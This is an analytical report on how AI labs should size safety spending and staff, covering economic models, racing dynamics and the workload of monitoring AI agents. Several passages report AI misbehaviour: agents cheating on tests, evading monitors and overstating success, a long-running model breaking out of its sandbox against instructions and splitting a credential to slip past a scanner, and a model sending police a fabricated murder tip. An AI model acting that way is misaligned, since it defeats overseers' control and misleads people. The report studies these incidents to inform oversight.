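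Deciding what to try next in research may not remain a human job for long. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful path, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The results show the models improving quickly at a part of research that people usually expect to remain human, but they don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had chosen poorly.

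### What this does to the value of a human researcher

How AI agents affect the value of an added safety researcher depends on the job. A researcher whose main skill is running well-specified experiments is worth less than before, because agents can do much of that work for the price of the compute. If AI could fully replace human researchers, no one would have reason to pay a person more than the cost of running an equally good AI.

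People who choose problems, design tests and check results are probably worth more, at least for now. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing code takes 60% of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 2.1 times faster, and checking and other tasks then take up 84% of it.

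Suppose each of the invented lab's 80 safety researchers used to complete one experiment a week, and can now check five that agents have run. Together they can check 400 a week. If the agents run 1,000 a week, another researcher adds five checked results, which makes hiring five times as valuable as before, while more agents add none. But if the safety team has only enough compute for 300 experiments a week, the current researchers can already check them all, so the lab should spend the money on compute instead of hiring.

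AI can also do some of the checking, which would reduce the need for people. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. In safety research, however, the agents doing the work may be the kind of system under study. In Gray Swan's tests, Anthropic's newest model cheated in about 4% of runs. At that rate, 1,000 experiments a week would include about 40 with untrustworthy results, and an AI reviewer with the same weaknesses as the agents could miss them.

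## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

Economists estimate how much a lab or a country should spend on safety by putting a money value on the harm avoided and comparing it with what the money would earn elsewhere. Their answers range from nothing to more than a quarter of national income. Much of that range comes from guesses about how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, which nobody has measured.

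### The marginal rule

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a disaster when a lab spends *x* dollars on safety, and *L* the loss if it happens. The expected harm is *p*(*x*)*L*. One more dollar lowers the probability by −*p*′(*x*), so it avoids −*p*′(*x*)*L* of expected harm. If that dollar would earn *m* elsewhere, the lab should keep moving money to safety while −*p*′(*x*)*L* is greater than *m*, and stop when the two are equal.

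The hypothetical lab from earlier has a budget of $5 billion a year. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Suppose also that each $1 billion of safety spending halves the remaining risk, and that each dollar spent elsewhere yields $1 of benefit.

| Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Harm avoided by the last $1 billion |
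|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $10 billion | |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.125% | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $4 billion | 0.06% | $0.63 billion | $0.63 billion |

The third billion is worth spending and the fourth is not. Counting in single dollars, the best amount is

*x* = *h* log₂(0.69 *pL* / *hm*)

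where *h* is the cost of halving the risk and *p* is the risk before any spending. A negative answer means that the lab should spend nothing. Here the formula gives $2.8 billion. Making safety work ten times more or less effective changes the answer a great deal:

| Cost of halving the risk | Best safety spending | Share of the lab's budget | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.6 billion | 12% | 0.01% |
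| $1 billion | $2.8 billion | 56% | 0.14% |
| $10 billion | None | 0% | 1% |

Optimal spending is highest in the middle row. When safety work is very effective, the lab can remove nearly all the risk cheaply and then stop. When it is very ineffective, even the first dollar avoids less than a dollar of harm. The lab's actual budget share of 3.8% is too low in the first two rows and too high in the third. Doubling what money earns elsewhere has a much smaller effect, lowering optimal spending in the middle row from $2.8 billion to $1.8 billion.

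The rule works only when returns diminish. If returns increase, the first billion could fail the test even though the first five billion together would pass.

### Jones's estimate for a whole country

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the rule to the United States. He started from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they assess safety regulations. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He compared this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

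The value of avoiding a risk is only an upper limit on what to spend, because spending may not remove it. Jones therefore wrote the rule as

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness term, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

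His full model has a single moment of danger, ten years away in the baseline. Without any spending, the risk of extinction is 1%. Spending can reduce that to no less than 0.5%, and spending a full year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
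| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In the baseline model, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending one-fifth as effective reduces optimal spending to zero.

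These shares look too high for the paper's assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000. The shares are probably too high because the model measures the value of life in years of income but counts ten years of spending as one. If all ten years were counted, the optimal share would be 15.8% for a risk of about 10%, and zero for any risk below about 2.4%.

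That correction weakens the case if the risk is near 1%, but not if it is near the typical expert estimate. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

His effectiveness assumption is pessimistic about small programs. If it takes a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, to remove half of the removable risk, then $1 billion removes only about 0.002% of that risk. AI safety is a small field, and its first few billion dollars could plausibly remove much more than that. The best level of spending might then be a tiny fraction of GDP and still be several times what labs spend now.

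### Gan's model of one lab's compute

A lab has a narrower choice than a country because its compute is limited and already in use. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

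At full speed the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. It finishes in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The 5% of all compute that goes to safety is about 9% of research compute, somewhat more than the 6% Anthropic reported.

The danger at any moment is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−*S*)

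State risk comes from using a model of a given ability, so it builds up every month. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, so it depends on how far capabilities advance. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S*, which takes about eight months of research at the 5% share, halves all later hazard.

In the model, a regulator divides the compute to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

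#### Who should pay

A lab can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research removes 25% more hazard per unit of compute, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab frees from capability research when the takeoff period ends. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute they could use.

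| Source of the extra safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could use all the freed compute | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers could use none of it | 0.111 |

If customers could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the takeoff period, the lab loses less by taking compute for safety research from them than from capability research. Below that break-even share, capability research should give up some compute as well.

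This threshold depends on how the lab divides its compute at the start. When capability research takes more than 64%, moving one percentage point of compute away from it causes so little delay that the lab should take the compute from research, however much customers can use. Anthropic may be in this position. Gan calculated from Anthropic's stock-listing documents that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the remaining 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

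#### Why early work does more

With a constant safety share, the regulator can raise safety from 5% to 14.8% of compute, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending the same service budget mostly at the start lowers it to 51%. Safety then starts at more than a third of all compute and falls to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

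Early safety work reduces the total hazard more than later work does, because knowledge gained at the start lowers the hazard at every later stage, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less when the work is done early, since the models they give up are weaker and the lab has less compute. Fixing safety's share for the whole period would therefore waste part of the budget.

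The case for starting early assumes that lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. Gan's baseline assumes that safety knowledge never loses value and that safety research stays equally productive throughout. He calculates that waiting could be better only if productivity rose more than threefold over the period. People who think the most dangerous behavior will appear only in very advanced models might expect a rise that large.

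#### What the model takes as given

Few of the inputs are measurements. Gan took three of the most important from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

- the 18-month takeoff period
- the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed
- a 40% chance under stricter regulation, which he treated as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start

He himself chose the starting compute shares, the square-root returns to safety compute, and the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

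The fall from 75% to 51% depends heavily on the third judgment, because Gan used it to set how productive safety research is. The front-loaded plan lowers the risk to 43% if the pause would lower it to 30%, and to 58% if the pause would lower it only to 50%. The result is best read as a consequence of the AI Futures Project's views, and is not independent evidence that safety research works that well.

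The model also does not determine how much customers should sacrifice, so the 11.5% limit is a policy choice. If customers still bore the whole burden, tripling the limit would lower the risk from 51% to 36%, and doubling it again would lower the risk only to 30%. To choose among these limits, the regulator would have to return to the marginal rule and put a value on both the services and the catastrophe.

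### Speed against safety

Economists had already studied the trade-off between growth and survival for whole societies. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports his conclusion that explosive growth is worth the risk only if people value extra income almost as much when they are rich as when they are poor, or if AI would greatly lengthen their lives through medical progress. Longer lives matter so much because a rich person values extra years of life more than extra consumption.

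Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They found that even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, society should accept an immediate extinction risk only if it was below 0.28%. Both approaches can make the choice look more limited than it is. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that extends Jones's 2024 paper, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of growing without advanced AI, each of which weakens the case for accepting a large risk.

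Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell made the best-known argument for speed. In their model, a society can go through a period when it is advanced enough to face great dangers but too poor to spend much on preventing them. Faster growth can lower total risk by shortening that period. The argument holds only if stagnation is also dangerous. It also assumes technology advances along a single path, while a lab can choose to advance safety instead of capabilities, as in Gan's model.

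*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. In this model, when the same industry resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go to speed and the risk of doom rises.

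They also found that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Whether a bigger budget for the whole lab makes the race safer or more dangerous also depends on whether there are more competitors than the critical number. With few competitors, a richer firm can afford more safety as well as more speed, so the risk can fall, but with many, extra resources make the race more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly found that making compute cheaper for every developer can reduce safety, while a large enough subsidy to a single developer can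 increase it, because that developer can win the race and still pay for safety.

These results depend on how the race works. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which players compete through an activity that kills everyone if it crosses an unknown threshold. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. Models this simple can show how competition might affect safety spending, but they are a poor guide to whether five labs are more dangerous than four.

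### Why a lab would choose less safety than society

A lab's owners can't lose more than the lab is worth. If the invented lab is worth $100 billion, its owners bear at most a tenth of the $1 trillion loss. The first $1 billion of safety spending then saves the world $5 billion but saves the owners only $0.5 billion, so a lab that weighed only its own losses would spend nothing on this risk. It would still pay for some safety work, since unreliable models drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, but that gives it more reason to prevent frequent, visible failures than rare disasters.

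Outsiders also get benefits that a lab doesn't count. Customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and patients would gain from earlier medical discoveries. These benefits are a reason for society to want faster development. A lab underspends on safety from society's point of view only if the uncounted harms are larger than the uncounted benefits, which is likely if the harms include many deaths.

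Rivalry widens the gap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how large a reduction in hazard would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. If three labs set a common pace to maximize their joint value, a month is worth accepting when it lowers total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate, *r*. For a lab that is racing, the required reduction is

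*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The first term is larger than *r* because each of the *N* labs counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the incentive to win the prize, where *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *κ* of 0.075 and *π* of one half, the total is about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the figure for a common pace.

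In this model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while at a common pace they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan set *κ* to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so the model can't show how strong the actual rivalry is. It does show that the labs themselves could prefer a much slower pace, even though their joint value excludes everyone else's losses.

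Rivalry can also undo part of what safety spending achieves. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute in his model, the labs raised capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute for customers. The risk still fell from 75% to 54%. When he made safety research more productive instead, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which uses a separate model of two firms, found that racing can persist even when safety advances at almost the maximum possible rate of capabilities progress.

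Whether one lab can improve matters by spending more on safety depends on how its rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to a safer pace. In Gan's racing model, rivals may do either. With three evenly matched labs, the other two slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is less.

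*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm facing a high enough risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither firm is confident enough that the other is rational, both race until the disaster happens.

A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experiment can't reproduce the stakes at a frontier lab, but this one suggests that a lab's safety spending may be most at risk when the lab is behind.

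A lab may also underspend because others can copy its findings. Suppose a testing method costs $60 million to develop and would save each of four labs $30 million in expected losses. The labs would save $120 million in total, but none would develop the method alone, because it would spend more than it saved. Each would rather wait for another lab to develop it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a similar temptation in product releases, where a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experience. Copying is a bigger problem for published research than for safeguards.

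### Disputed risks and mixed effects

Some safety work also makes models more capable, so the marginal rule has to use the net effect on risk. In the first example, spending $1 billion halved the risk from 1% to 0.5%. If the same work also sped up capabilities enough to raise the remaining risk by a fifth, to 0.6%, it would avoid $4 billion of harm instead of $5 billion. If it doubled the remaining risk, the risk would return to 1% and the work would avoid no harm.

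Gan tested a milder case in which a unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Under a constant safety share, the chance of catastrophe rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%. That is reassuring for work such as testing for dangerous capabilities, which probably helps capabilities even less. But training models to follow instructions may help capabilities far more than a fifth as much as capability research does.

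The larger dispute is over how likely an AI catastrophe is. Gan uses 75% and 25%, Jones uses 1%, and some critics think the chance is too small to plan around. Gan's funding threshold doesn't depend on the level of risk, and if the full-speed risk is 5%, his front-loaded plan still cuts it roughly in half, to 2.6%. But halving a 5% risk is worth much less than halving a 75% risk, so a critic could accept the whole model and still want a far smaller service budget.

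Growiec and Prettner replied to such critics. Even using probabilities that match the low estimates of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who doubts that AI threatens human survival, they found that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. That figure assumes that the payment makes AI completely safe, so the right amount to spend could be far lower if money removes only a little of the risk.

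Spending on safety can still be worthwhile even if the estimated risk is low. If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 0.01% risk of death is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the country. A $1 billion safety program would pay for itself if it removed 0.3% of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, it would have to remove only 0.003%. This calculation gives no weight to people in other countries or future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to support much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

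Critics can object that nobody could tell whether a program had removed 0.3% of a 0.01% risk, and that the same arithmetic would support spending on almost any imaginable disaster. This is a good objection when both the risk and the effect of the work are guesses. It is weaker for harms that labs can already observe, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, because a lab can estimate how often these happen and test whether more safety work makes them rarer.

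## Estimating staff from the safety work to be done

A lab can also work out its safety staff without choosing a ratio or estimating how much risk a dollar removes. It lists the safety tasks it has to do, estimates the hours for each, adds cover for absence and emergencies, and derives the headcount. Nuclear plants set minimum crews in a similar way. As a formula:

staff = (*v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …) / *H* + *R*

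Here *v* is how many times a year the lab does a task, *h* is the hours it takes each time, *H* is the hours one person works in a year after leave, illness and training, and *R* is a reserve for emergencies.

### What goes on the list

Much of the safety work a lab has to do follows from its own safety framework. A lab that promises to test new models for dangerous capabilities has to run those tests at every release, and a promise to monitor its agents creates work every day. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the danger from the company's own models, has separate entries for monitoring its coding agent, monitoring code changes, security monitoring, reports from outside users, responding to problems, and protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Laws and voluntary commitments can add more work.

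The hours for each task are harder to estimate. Eleven people contributed to METR's November 2026 update on what public models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to be informative. Someone then has to build new tests, which takes much longer than rerunning the old ones.

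Outside reviews also take up staff time. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a nonpublic document with an internal review of its report and some results of its internal monitoring. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had patched by August, according to rud.is. Responding to three weeks of one outsider's testing can take a lab's staff much more time than the testing itself.

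The staff hours needed for abuse response depend almost entirely on automation because the volume is so large. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for a minute would have taken about 180 people working full-time, so software probably made most of these decisions.

The invented lab from earlier has 120 safeguards engineers. Suppose they do all of the following work in a year:

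| Task | Times a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new model for dangerous capabilities | 12 | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| Build or update a classifier or monitor | 20 | 3,200 | 64,000 |
| Read a flagged conversation | 60,000 | 1/6 | 10,000 |
| Staff a response post day and night | 2 | 8,760 | 17,520 |
| Prepare for an outside review | 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | | | 147,520 |

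If each person works 1,700 hours a year after leave, illness and training, the lab needs 87 people, before any reserve. Unlike a ratio, this figure is built from separate estimates that a critic can dispute. Someone who thinks 87 is too low can argue that a capability test takes 8,000 hours, which would add 28 people.

No frontier lab appears to have published such a table. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs track how researchers divide their time and how much capacity they have for oversight. That data would supply many of the numbers missing from the table.

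### Anthropic's monitoring figures

Anthropic has published enough about one task, monitoring its own AI agents, to allow a rough calculation. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at once in August 2026. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Its online monitor, which can stop an action before it happens, blocked about one in 47,000.

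That comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions a month. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 1,770 hours, or 11 people working 160 hours a month. The five minutes is an assumption, and some blocks may not need a review, since the monitor has already prevented the action. 杨 points out that the block rate isn't an error rate. Some blocked actions were presumably harmless, and the monitor may have let some harmful ones through.

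Other monitors work offline, reading transcripts of what agents have already done. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, by Anthropic's figures. A second automated stage then filters out false alarms and passes on about 50 a week to the company's researchers, according to rud.is. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, the staff required depends on how many of the 100,000 people read:

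| What people read each week | Transcripts | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 escalated | 50 | 8 hours of one person's week |
| The 50, plus 600 others at random | 650 | 2.7 people |
| One in ten of those flagged | 10,000 | 42 people |
| Everything flagged | 100,000 | 417 people |

These figures assume a full forty-hour week of reading. Allowing for leave, illness and training would raise them by about a fifth.

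The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2,000, even though they describe the same company in the same week. No plausible change to the ten minutes would matter nearly as much. The required staff therefore depends mainly on how far the lab trusts its automated triage, the software that decides which transcripts people see. Reasonable estimates range from one person, for someone who thinks the triage is nearly perfect, to hundreds, for someone who thinks it is unreliable.

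### How far to trust the triage

Most of the reading comes from false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) tested a method in which Claude rates the safety of each of its own conversations with users. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 false alarms, which 42 people would need a week to read. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of people needed to about four.

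Because harmful conversations are rare, missed cases have almost no effect on the amount of reading, but they determine how much harm goes undetected. They are also much harder to count. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

OpenAI ran a similar monitor on tens of millions of sessions by its own coding agents over five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal attacks, and no real session triggered the highest level. The monitor also caught every problem that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, though the monitor may have missed problems that employees didn't notice either.

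OpenAI's 1,000 alerts come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. That may be a coincidence, or the labs may have adjusted their monitors' thresholds to produce about as many alerts as their staff can read. If so, the workload is a result of the headcount, and the low number of escalated transcripts is not evidence that a few hours of reading a week is enough.

Monitoring probably misses cases. On July 18, 2026, during a test on randomly chosen websites, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up eyewitness account of an unsolved murder. Anthropic found the message in its test logs on September 28, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts. Police criticized the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

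*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% of them and severe overstatement of success in about another 2%. If a lab had a million sessions a week and 2% of them deserved a human reader, it would need 83 people to read them. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Zhang's organization, Transluce, so the rate inside a frontier lab could be quite different.

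Triage may also get worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on the UK institute's tests of unreleased models, concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A lab that set its staffing by last year's error rate could then have too few people to read alerts, even if the number of alerts stayed the same.

The lab can measure the software's error rate by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it discarded. If they read *n* transcripts and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious cases is below about 3/*n*. With a sample of 300, there could still be up to 1,000 serious cases among each week's 100,000 flagged transcripts. Reading 600 a week for a year and finding nothing serious would lower that limit to about ten a week. This would take 2.5 people, which seems few compared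 with the 417 needed to read every flagged transcript, and it would give both sides of the argument a measured error rate to use.

The year-long sample depends, though, on the agents and monitors staying the same. Labs now release models every few months or faster, and each new model makes earlier samples less relevant. The sample also covers only transcripts that a monitor flagged. Anthropic's monitors examined 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, and rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in that category. If the monitors examined all of that traffic and flagged it at the same rate, it would produce 500 times as many alerts.

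More reading hours also don't guarantee careful reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests and stop paying close attention over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that long use of AI wears down the skills oversight requires. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each blocked decision would get through 96 in an eight-hour day, most of them probably harmless. If people can do this well for only four hours a day, the estimate rises from 11 reviewers to 22.

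Some failures have little to do with how much the staff can read. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of the agent incidents on its list, if companies had applied it. After incidents in Anthropic's test environments, the office of US Representative Casar asked the company whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". A company can answer that question from a list that assigns each task to a named person, but not from a headcount.

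### OpenAI's long-running model and spare capacity

The list so far covers work that a lab can schedule, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes unscheduled work. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some employees monitored access, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

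In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never checked the whole credential.

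OpenAI paused access and started several pieces of work:

- It wrote new evaluations based on the failures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.
- It gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company restored limited access and kept tuning the monitor, which at first interrupted users too often.

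OpenAI doesn't say how many people were involved or how long the pause lasted, so the case can't be used to estimate how big a reserve should be. But it is good evidence that a lab needs one. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". If that is right, every new kind of model is likely to create unplanned safety work, and the people who can do it are mostly those who run the planned tests and monitors.

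A fully occupied team is slow to respond even when it has enough people on average. Under the standard formula for one team handling jobs that arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait before a job starts is

wait = average job length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the fraction of time the team is busy. If the average job takes two weeks:

| Share of time the team is busy | Average wait |
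|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 18 weeks |
| 95% | 38 weeks |

A lab would handle a serious incident first, but that would delay other safety work, such as tests for the next release.

The invented lab's scheduled work needs 87 of its 120 safeguards engineers. If it has two incidents a year, each taking 40 people for six weeks, it needs 127 people during an incident and is seven short. If both incidents happen at once, it is 47 short. An annual average doesn't show these shortages, because the incidents need only 11 people when averaged over the year, so the lab would appear to have 22 to spare.

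Incidents seem to happen in clusters. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that the known cases of the company's agents breaking containment belonged to one cluster in May and June 2026, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures (*Media Monitor*, 2026, a summary on Newsroom America of an MIT Technology Review article). By late September OpenAI had found another breakout, paused training of its latest models, and begun reviewing logs of agent activity back to January.

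Reviewing old logs can take more work than the original monitoring. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. At ten minutes each, reading the flagged transcripts would have taken about 900 people a full year. Anthropic used its own models for much of the work, but didn't find an incident from January until August.

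A lab can use some of its reserve for other work until it is needed. Safety researchers can put their projects aside for a few weeks, and capabilities staff can help with systems they built, though people who have never investigated an incident will be slow at first. The lab can also reassign compute. Chen said OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its compute from training toward safety.

The lab can also pause to give its staff more time. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused some training environments for weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August. A small staff mainly causes delays if the lab has a firm rule that nothing restarts until the review is finished, but without that rule the lab may restart before the work is done. How much spare capacity a lab needs therefore depends partly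 on how willing it is to pause.

### What a task list leaves out

A list can include only the risks that someone has thought of. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with its human feedback contractors. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. There were therefore no alerts to read, and the method used above would have assigned no staff to this traffic.

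According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), the February 2026 Risk Report didn't reveal the gap because it didn't cover the contractor system. Anthropic later had a model scan the saved conversations, and people checked the 62 flagged ones that didn't come from deliberate testing. They found no misuse of concern. The checking was perhaps ten hours' work, but it happened only after someone noticed that the task was missing.

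Cyberattacks raise the same problem on a larger scale. They aren't among the four threat models in Anthropic's safety framework, yet rud.is found that cyberattacks drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. A task list based only on the framework's threat models would have included no hours for them. A lab can reduce this problem by paying a few people to look for missing tasks, but the method doesn't provide a way to estimate how many.

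Research doesn't take a fixed number of hours either, so the invented lab can't derive its 80 safety researchers from workload, as it did its 87 engineers. It has to judge the marginal returns of adding researchers instead. A workload estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum for operational work, with research staff added on top. That minimum may matter less than the research staff for a lab whose main worry is that nobody yet knows how to align much more capable models.

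The lab also writes much of its own task list, so it can reduce the staff it needs by promising less. If the invented lab tests for four kinds of dangerous capability and drops one, it saves 12,000 hours a year, or seven people. Monitoring a fifth as much traffic would cut the alerts by about four-fifths. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has redefined one of its policy's thresholds, and that its models at the time did not meet the new version. Such a change can sensibly correct a badly drawn rule, but it can also remove work the old rule would have required. When a lab's estimate of its required staff falls, outsiders would need the old and new task lists to tell whether the work got faster or the lab stopped doing some of it.

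## What staffing evidence from other hazardous work shows

A lab can use a task list to work out how many people its planned work needs, but not how much harm additional people would prevent. Researchers have measured this in hospital nursing by comparing staffing with deaths. Space flight, nuclear power and software security offer less direct evidence, though some of the work in those fields is more like a lab's than nursing is.

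### Patients per nurse

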